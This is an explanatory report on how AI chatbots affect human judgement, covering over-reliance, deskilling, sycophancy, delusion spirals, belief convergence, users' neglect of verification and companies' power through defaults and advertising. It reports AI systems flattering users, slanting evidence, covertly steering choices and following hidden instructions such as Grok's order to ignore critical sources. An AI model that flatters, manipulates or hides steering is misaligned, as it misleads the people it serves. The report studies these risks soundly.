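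The online experiment tested whether people would be more careful with something at stake. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus a lottery entry, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. But payment and feedback also helped people on the one puzzle they did without the chatbot. Compared with that puzzle, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was about 19 points lower in the paid group and about 12 points lower in the unpaid group. People also rarely get such immediate feedback outside experiments. Someone who takes bad advice about a pension, for example, may not find out for decades.

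These results don't show whether people copied the chatbot's answer or read its explanation carefully and found it convincing, because both would produce the same data. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. In the laboratory, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than they managed alone. If they had relied on a chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time to leave them no worse off than working alone.

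Surrender therefore does little harm on questions that AI nearly always gets right. It matters more on harder questions, where the best response may be to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from AI makes people less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

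People need skill to notice a bad answer, and they get skill from practice. In one of the experiments reviewed in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted use of a chatbot for mathematics. The students did better while practising, but when they later worked without AI, they did worse than a control group that had never had it.

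Even brief help from AI can leave people less able to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026), 354 people were given a series of fraction problems. Some had an assistant that would supply the solution if they typed "answer?". When they had to continue without it, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. In a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin, access to AI reduced people's mastery of a software library that was new to them.

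In the mathematics and programming experiments, people mostly failed to learn something rather than lost a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

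A fall of six percentage points could lead to deaths if it lasted, but the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so it can't rule out other causes. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Based on the study's 1,443 examinations, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study of the same question, describes the evidence as scarce.

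*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards. In another study, people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over several weeks. The review concludes that these results do not yet establish lasting skill loss. Surveys can't settle the matter either. One survey of 666 people found that heavy users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

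Surrender and lack of skill can also reinforce each other. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports interviews with software engineering students who had stopped evaluating what AI gave them. When they got stuck, they asked the AI for more instead of repairing their own understanding. One student had used it for unfamiliar parts of a project, where it "started changing a ton of things at once", so the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how someone who starts using AI for convenience could become unable to check its work.

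### Hearing one's own views repeated

Sycophancy undermines judgement even if the user is still thinking hard, because the model has slanted the evidence in their favour.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

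The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one came away about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

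That experiment compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot talking people into an apology. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But a neutral chatbot is an imperfect baseline too, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

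Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these trials, in which 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Its users became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. It had no detectable effect on their humility, their certainty about their own views, or the time they spent with others. These changes are small, but they affect people's relationships with friends who might otherwise tell them they are wrong.

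The evidence on political views is clearer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief chats with sycophantic models made people's views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused most of the shift in opinion, while validation mainly made the chat enjoyable. A model that stopped validating people could therefore still distort their views by selecting which facts to tell them.

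Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why such selection would mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a user has seen some evidence $d_0$ and settled on a hypothesis $h^*$. An unbiased source would supply the next piece of evidence, $d_1$, from the world. A sycophantic one supplies an example that fits $h^*$. The user takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the hypotheses that users might start from and the examples they might receive, the result is

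$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The left side is the average belief in a hypothesis $h$ after the conversation, and the right side is the belief before it. Users as a group learn nothing, yet each grows more confident in the hypothesis they happened to pick.

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed, although the example fits both rules. After three rounds with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% had found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random-number group, but even if all its dropouts had failed, its success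 rate would still have been about four times that of the ordinary chatbot group.

### Delusions after long chatbot use

Press reports and lawsuits have described delusions, self-harm and suicide after heavy use of agreeable chatbots. The reports show that a chatbot can go along with a delusion for hours or days when a friend would probably have objected. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic.

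News reports and lawsuits don't show how often chatbots may contribute to psychosis, because journalists and lawyers hear about the worst outcomes and seldom about people who had similar conversations without harm. So many people use chatbots that some would develop psychosis in any given month for unrelated reasons, and some of those would talk to a chatbot about it. To estimate the extra risk, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

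Cause is hard to establish for the same reason. A person who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot, so the long conversations could be a symptom of the illness, make it worse, or both.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of how a chatbot might contribute to delusions. A user suggests, for example, that there is a secret pattern in stock prices. The chatbot agrees, so the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. In the model, even an ideally rational user can spiral into delusion this way. So a spiral doesn't require mental illness or stupidity, but the model can't be used to estimate how many real people are at risk.

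The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is slightly reassuring, because users' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. But the participants discussed everyday problems, and the chatbot began every session with no memory of earlier ones. A trial like this could easily miss a rare reaction to one unbroken conversation.

### Why people's usual checks may fail

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes a single explanation for much of this. It starts from "epistemic vigilance", the psychologist Dan Sperber's term for how people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. People notice hesitation, vagueness and self-interest, and they tend to accept a claim if nothing makes them suspicious.

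Maynard suggests that chatbots, even honest ones, seldom put people on their guard. He calls their fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals". In a person, speaking fluently on a difficult subject usually takes knowledge, and helping patiently takes some goodwill. A language model does both easily, whether or not its answer is right, so these qualities are real but weak evidence of reliability. People have learned to discount advertising because they can see who profits from it, but a chatbot has no visible stake in its answer, though the company behind it may have one.

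The hypothesis would also explain why people ask chatbots to do the evaluating, and why they miss flattery with no sign of scheming. Maynard expects the effect to weaken when people have been warned, know the subject, compare sources or keep seeing the AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave's results with instant feedback fit the last of these conditions.

Researchers could test the idea by showing people equally fluent text from humans and from AI, with the same number of errors, and seeing which they believe more. They could also add hesitation to an AI's answers, or have it state the limits of its knowledge, and check whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A longer study could follow new users to see whether they learn to be suspicious of AI, as people did with advertising.

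The evidence on whether people stay vigilant towards AI is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, as we would expect if their vigilance were failing. But when Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies labelled as coming from a human or an AI, people trusted the AI less, yet its flattery influenced them just as much, so their vigilance did not protect them. Maynard speculates that clever people might be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are better at rationalising what it tells them. Shaw and Nave found the reverse on their puzzles, where people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers from the AI.

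### When everyone consults the same source

If many people ask similar models the same question, they may end up with the same answer and the same mistake. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that beliefs could converge in this way because developers train their systems on overlapping data for similar purposes. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists this convergence separately from the reinforcement of existing beliefs. The two seem to have opposite effects, since sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already think, and so away from each other. Both could happen at once if people hear agreement on subjects they have opinions about and a standard answer on the rest.

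Convergence matters because a group often knows more than any of its members. If each person brings some private knowledge, their errors partly cancel out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who see an AI's reasoning trust it more and make less use of what only they know. An explanation meant to help people check an answer may therefore reduce the information the group uses.

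Convergence could also reinforce itself, since people publish text that AI has shaped and developers train the next models on it. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes this loop with equations in which feedback can improve, stabilise or degrade knowledge. In the degrading case, the more people depend on AI, the lower the level at which human thinking, data and models all settle. The equations show what would follow from such a loop but don't measure how strong it is in reality.

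Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI could reduce humanity's ability to form accurate beliefs through manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and models draw on. They expect these three problems to amplify one another. The paper's 30 authors include Hackenburg, Costello and Pelrine, who worked on the persuasion experiments.

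This argument describes a risk and does not predict that decline will happen. Its account of how the parts combine is plausible but hard to test, because most experiments study one part at a time. Yang and colleagues think homogenisation is already under way, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for surrender or sycophancy, which researchers have shown in controlled trials.

### How AI could improve people's knowledge

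The same experiments also show that AI can help people. Shaw and Nave's participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right, and accurate chatbots talked many of Costello and colleagues' participants out of conspiracy theories. Maynard grants that AI gives legal and medical information to people who could not otherwise get any. These people often have to choose between an unchecked answer and none.

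The design of the AI tool also makes a large difference. Bastani and colleagues tested a second version of their chatbot that tutored students through the problems, and it largely removed the harm to students' later unaided work. Batista and Griffiths' participants did five times better when the same model showed them examples that didn't depend on their guesses. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* describes possible tools that would trace where a claim comes from and collect the best arguments on each side. It adds that getting people to care about accuracy may be the larger task.

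Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

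## Why do people do so little to protect themselves?

Many people neither check what a chatbot tells them nor choose one that challenges them, though doing either could help them avoid some of this harm. People have long neglected information security in similar ways, and companies have measured this neglect.

Two-factor sign-in requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. It takes a few minutes to set up, yet few people choose it. Under 10% of Google's users had turned it on by January 2018, according to a company engineer quoted in *Less than 10% of Gmail users enabled two-factor authentication* (Paganini, 2018). On X, 2.6% of active users had it on in the second half of 2021, according to X's *Account Security*. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reports that in May 2022 it was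 used by 16.5% of users on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and 6.4% on npm, a library of shared code. Programmers generally know what a thief can do with a password, so ignorance can't be the main reason.

In surveys, people claim to do much better. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026) reports that 53% said in 2025 that they regularly used multi-factor sign-in, the general name for such methods. They may use it for their bank and not for social media, or they may be exaggerating. That share had fallen from 94% in 2022, while awareness of the method had risen. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026), a newer survey of 5,000 people, found that 21% knew how to use it but had never started or had stopped.

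### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Security experts used to put such behaviour down to laziness. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that it was rational. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, usually every day, but it only helps the few who would otherwise have become victims. If advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by $\Delta p$, and each victim suffers harm $H$, it is worth following only when

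$$\text{yearly cost of following it} < \Delta p \times H.$$

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped every attack would save time overall only if following it took each user less than one second a day.

Herley applied this to phishing, which he estimated caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Spending one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Herley counted mainly time because US banks usually refunded stolen money. He also noted that advice accumulates, citing a US government list of 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

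The argument is strongest against daily chores and weaker against two-factor sign-in, which takes little effort once it is set up. When GitHub required it of people who contribute code, about 95% adopted it, according to IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024), so the effort was evidently bearable. Averages also hide how badly some victims suffer. People buy insurance because one ruinous loss is worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount. For the same reason, a user might reasonably put in more effort than the average loss would justify.

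### When is an AI answer worth checking?

People seldom check AI answers against their sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults for a month in 2025. When Google put an AI summary at the top of the results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query, but they did not assign summaries at random, so the summaries may not have caused all of it.

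People seem to check few references even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on only about 12% of the references from the system whose references they used most, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to settle anything, but people outside a study have less reason to check.

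Herley's rule shows when this neglect is sensible. A check is worthwhile if

$$c < p \times d \times H,$$

where $c$ is the time it takes, $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check reveals the mistake, and $H$ is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, expressed as time.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a chatbot 10 routine questions a day, and each answer takes three minutes to check. Five per cent of the answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of the mistakes, and a mistake that gets through wastes 15 minutes on average. Checking every answer would take 30 minutes a day, or about 183 hours a year, and save about 37 hours. A three-minute check saves time on average only if an uncaught mistake would waste more than 75 minutes.

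The table keeps the same error rate and the same chance of catching a mistake, but varies the question.

| Question (invented numbers) | Time to check | Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Average time saved by checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed a film? | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 2 seconds | No |
| What is a good recipe for tonight? | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2.4 minutes | No, but it's close |
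| Does this trip need a visa? | 10 minutes | 40 hours | 1.6 hours | Yes |
| Should I move my pension? | 3 hours | 500 hours | 20 hours | Yes |

Two checks a month on questions like the visa question would take four hours a year and save about 38 hours. That is slightly more than the user would save by checking all the everyday answers, for about a fiftieth of the effort. So the best policy is to accept most errors and check the answers where a mistake would do serious harm.

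People probably don't choose their checks this way. F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and the United States for *AI chatbots* (2026). It found that 89.5% of users considered checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, but 35.5% rarely or never did it. The most common reason for not questioning an answer, given by 47.3%, was that it sounded right. How an answer sounds reveals little about how much harm a mistake would do. Polished output may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced something like a document or a program, though they may have tested it outside the chat.

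Some answers are also hard to check. In F-Secure's survey, 37.5% of users said they had no reliable source to check against. This is especially likely with personal advice, such as whether to leave a partner. Others choose a poor check, and 35.3% had used AI to fact-check AI. If the second system tends to make the same mistakes as the first, $d$ is small, and the user becomes more confident but not much more accurate.

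Herley's rule also leaves out what a manipulator could gain by harming many people slightly, because it is based on the harm to each person separately. Suppose a chatbot steers its users towards products that are each overpriced by 50 cents. Preventing that wouldn't be worth three minutes of any one buyer's time, but if buyers all ignored it, the seller would gain $50 million over 100 million purchases.

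### Why beliefs are harder to guard than accounts

Unlike victims of theft, people who have been misled often have no reason to be more careful next time, because they feel well informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did.

People also tend to think others are easier to influence than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described this in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), and many later studies have found it. Someone who thinks this way could support protection for the public and still see no need to switch it on for themselves.

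A source that is usually right gives people little practice at catching mistakes. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched for faults. After about 20 minutes, people missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching for faults was their only task, people caught failures well in both conditions. Most people who use a chatbot have other tasks too. Better models also make each check less worthwhile. In the invented example, if only 1% of answers were wrong, a three-minute check would be worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than six hours.

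Finally, part of the harm falls on others. GitHub required two-factor sign-in partly because a thief who takes over one programmer's account can put malicious code into software that many people use. False beliefs can spread in a similar way, and 20.8% of the AI users in F-Secure's survey had shared an answer before verifying it. Even a perfectly rational user who considered only the harm to themselves would therefore check too little.

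### Does training help?

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a very short lesson that told 76 people to reason for themselves before relying on AI, confirm important information through a separate source, and be suspicious of urgent requests. Another 75 people had a three-minute lesson on conventional topics such as passwords and backups. Both groups then judged factual statements, suspicious emails and ethical dilemmas in the same 18-question test.

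The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest improvement was in checking claims against a source, where scores rose from 43.4% to 54.4%. Scores on ethical questions also rose. The differences in the other three parts, which included spotting doubtful statements and handling suspicious emails, could be due to chance.

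The trial did not answer the most important questions. Participants took the test immediately after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. They said what they would do, but did not have to do it with a real chatbot while in a hurry. Some questions also closely followed the lesson. For example, the lesson covered verifying urgent requests through another channel, and one question was about how to respond to an email in which the chief executive asks for gift cards.

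"Inoculation" against misinformation means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used YouTube advertisements to show people short videos about such techniques. When tested within about a day, viewers were roughly 5% better at recognising a technique than people who had not seen the videos. The effect was small, but the researchers measured it outside the laboratory and after a delay.

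In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit of an inoculation game lasted at least three months when they tested people regularly, but had largely faded after two months when they did not. Researchers also dispute what the games teach. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any news false, without getting better at telling true from false. Such suspicion could do more harm than good with a chatbot that is usually right.

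Training may work better on people who have seen that they can be fooled. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to recognise advertisements that relied on bogus authorities. The lesson made people most resistant if they had first discovered that such an advertisement had fooled them. A chatbot company could run a similar exercise, but it would have little commercial reason to show customers how easily its product misleads them.

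Even good training reaches few people. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's 2025 survey, 55% had no access to cybersecurity training and only 32% had used any. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 58% of AI users had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. People can also take in only so much advice. The share who felt so overwhelmed by security information that they did nothing rose from 34% to 43% in three years, according to CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026). A lesson can take just three minutes, but people have to keep spending time on the checking it recommends.

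### Are people warier than they look?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda assume. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and consider who is making it, so most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If he is right, people who never open a source may still be checking answers in their heads.

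There is good evidence that people scrutinise arguments they think are someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were another participant's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they did so more often when the answer was wrong. In Velez and colleagues' trial, eight weeks of covert persuasion had a very small effect, which also fits Mercier's view.

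But wariness of weak arguments doesn't protect people when a chatbot reasons well from an invented fact, because a reader who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it. Cognitive surrender is a further problem. Shaw and Nave's participants could have found the chatbot's mistakes by reasoning alone, but mostly didn't.

Herley had a different reason not to worry, as he thought users judged the average harm from online attacks better than experts, who focus on the worst case. That is plausible for phishing, but people who act on a chatbot's bad advice often never connect the result to it, so they have much less experience to judge the risk by.

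## How much power do AI companies have through default settings?

If few people protect themselves, the settings that companies choose for them matter a lot. A company can change a default for all its users overnight, without persuading or training anyone, so it can easily use defaults to protect people or to influence them.

### How many people keep the defaults?

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In December 2026 the company said it had over 100 million paying subscribers, which is roughly one in twelve weekly users according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That total includes business plans, so the share of people who chose to pay for their own subscription is lower. Figures for rival chatbots are older and count monthly users. Google reported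 650 million for its Gemini app in October 2025, and Meta reported a billion for Meta AI in May 2025.

People on free plans mostly get whatever model the company picks. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI upgraded the free plan's default model to GPT-5.6 Luna and lifted the limit on text messages, according to 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Hundreds of millions of people therefore started using a different model without doing anything.

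AI companies publish little about how many users adjust a chatbot's tone, memory or standing instructions, but their figures on model choice suggest that few users pick a model themselves. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the Plus plan used one on a given day. After OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically when a question seems to need it, the shares soon rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model with devoted fans, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share was higher among users who could choose it, because free users did not have that option.

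### How strong is the effect of a default?

The Decision Lab's *The Power of Default Choices* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled 58 experiments on defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations. At that rate, if half of people would otherwise choose an option, roughly three quarters choose it when it is the default. The results varied a lot, and in two experiments people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

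The true average is probably smaller, because journals prefer to publish striking results. Nobody seems to have settled how much smaller it is for defaults alone. But researchers have tried to correct for this bias across all "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A large meta-analysis of nudges reported an average effect of 0.43. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes two reanalyses that reduced this average, one to about zero and the other to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would raise the 50% in the example above to about 52%.

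That correction is weak evidence about defaults, because it averages them with reminders, labels and other nudges that may be much less effective. The blog The Behavioral Scientist notes that some types of nudge kept an effect after correction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that an average over such different studies is meaningless. The same objection applies to the figure of 0.68, so neither number is a good guide to what a particular default will do. Results from companies that changed a default for everyone are more useful, although companies choose which of those results to announce.

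### Two security defaults that worked better than advice

Google advised its users for years to turn on two-step sign-in, but few did, so in 2021 the company began turning it on for them. Kim (2022), Google's director of account security, reported in the company announcement *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% among them. Kim advised everyone else to turn it on too, and said Google would otherwise do it for them.

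The 50% is only a rough guide to what the default achieved, because Google did not run an experiment. 9to5Google reports that Google compared enrolled accounts with accounts that were not enrolled, and Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* adds that Google did not disclose how many accounts thieves had broken into. Google also started with accounts already set up for a second step, such as those with a phone number, and their owners may have been more careful anyway. Still, the default clearly solved the problem of adoption, which advice had failed to do.

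A 2020 change to the default settings in Google's Chrome browser protected people from an attack most had never heard of. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a visitor who has signed in. Browsers used to attach a site's cookies to every request they sent to that site, even requests triggered by a different site. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser ask their bank to transfer money, and the request would appear to come from the signed-in customer.

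Since 2016, website developers had been able to prevent this by adding a "SameSite" label to their cookies, but most never did. Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020) announced that Chrome would start restricting unlabelled cookies. Developers who needed the old behaviour would have to ask for it. According to Chromium's *Launch Timeline*, the change began reaching users that February, stopped in April because of the pandemic, resumed in July and was due to cover all users from 11 August.

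Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *The State of the SameSite*, tracked 500,000 popular websites until March 2021. After four years of notice and two rounds of enforcement, only 18.94% had chosen their own cookie policy, so most sites relied on the default for protection. The new default also broke about 19% of the functions that relied on unlabelled cookies being sent between sites, and 77.5% of the broken functions served online advertising.

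The protection had gaps. During Chromium's discussion of the plan in 2019, a Microsoft engineer warned that it would stop people from signing in to many sites that used Microsoft accounts. Chrome therefore exempted new cookies for their first two minutes. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that an attacker could exploit this exemption by causing a site to issue a new cookie and attacking within two minutes. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 49% used sign-in services with this weakness, including those of Google and Facebook. The study measured what the default covered, but neither it nor Chromium's account gives the number of attacks prevented.

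A protective default would be harder to design for a chatbot than for a browser. A browser either sends a cookie or doesn't, so engineers can state a rule about cookies exactly and test whether the browser follows it. Nobody can define flattery or misleading emphasis that precisely, so a chatbot that tried to avoid them would sometimes withhold deserved praise or argue with a user who was right.

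### What does an AI company set for everyone?

| Setting | What it determines | What a user can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Which answers the company rewards in training, such as accurate or agreeable ones | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions | Rules that the company adds to each conversation before the user's first message | Nothing, and often the user can't read them |
| Tone | How warm, long or blunt the answers are | Pick a style or write instructions |
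| Memory | What the chatbot keeps from earlier conversations | Delete memories or turn the feature off |
| Sources | Which websites it searches and cites | Ask for particular sources |
| Advertising | Whether ads appear and what information selects them | Pay for a plan without ads, or limit personalisation |
| Choice of model | How capable the model is and how long it reasons | Pick another, mostly on paid plans |

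Training goals and hidden instructions probably affect the content of answers most, and users have no control over either. They give the company more power than an ordinary default does, because users can opt out only by switching to a different chatbot.

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had changed the training goals by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI released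 the update without a specific test for sycophancy.

Hidden instructions can change answers even faster, because the company doesn't have to retrain the model. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI said someone had altered its instructions without authorisation. In July, Grok publicly praised Hitler after new instructions told it not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours.

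People noticed the May and July episodes because the results were bizarre or offensive. The February instruction was subtler, and users discovered it because Grok's responses revealed it when they asked. An instruction to speak slightly more kindly of one politician, and not to disclose that instruction, could have stayed in place much longer.

These cases show that companies have power over what chatbots write, but not that this gives them power over what people believe. Nobody measured whether Grok's users changed their minds, and Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect on participants. But with so many users, even a tiny effect matters. If a default changed the opinion of one ChatGPT user in a thousand, that would be 1.2 million people, and an experiment the size of Velez and colleagues' would be far too small to detect the change.

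### How far has advertising got?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries, by the company's count, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The number of advertisers in late August was 20,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Only the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, carry ads.

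According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. It labels the ads and separates them from the answer. It doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not the conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can remove ads by accepting fewer messages a day.

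OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another selects the ads, though the second includes a language model that reads the conversation. By OpenAI's account, then, advertisers cannot currently bid for a place inside the model, as Huntley imagined they might. The developer Simon Willison writes that his biggest concern has always been that ads would start to influence answers directly. Users could hardly tell if that happened. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of user trust, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot deserves that trust, because most of Sabour and colleagues' participants found an assistant helpful while it was secretly steering them towards a bad choice.

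The pressure on OpenAI to earn more from ads will probably grow. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar per user per year at most, whereas a Go subscription costs $96 a year. One way to increase ad revenue would be to make ads more persuasive. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. In September, the company started testing "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). An ad that users can talk to might be more persuasive than one they can only view, just as conversations persuaded people more than written messages did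 in AISI's experiments.

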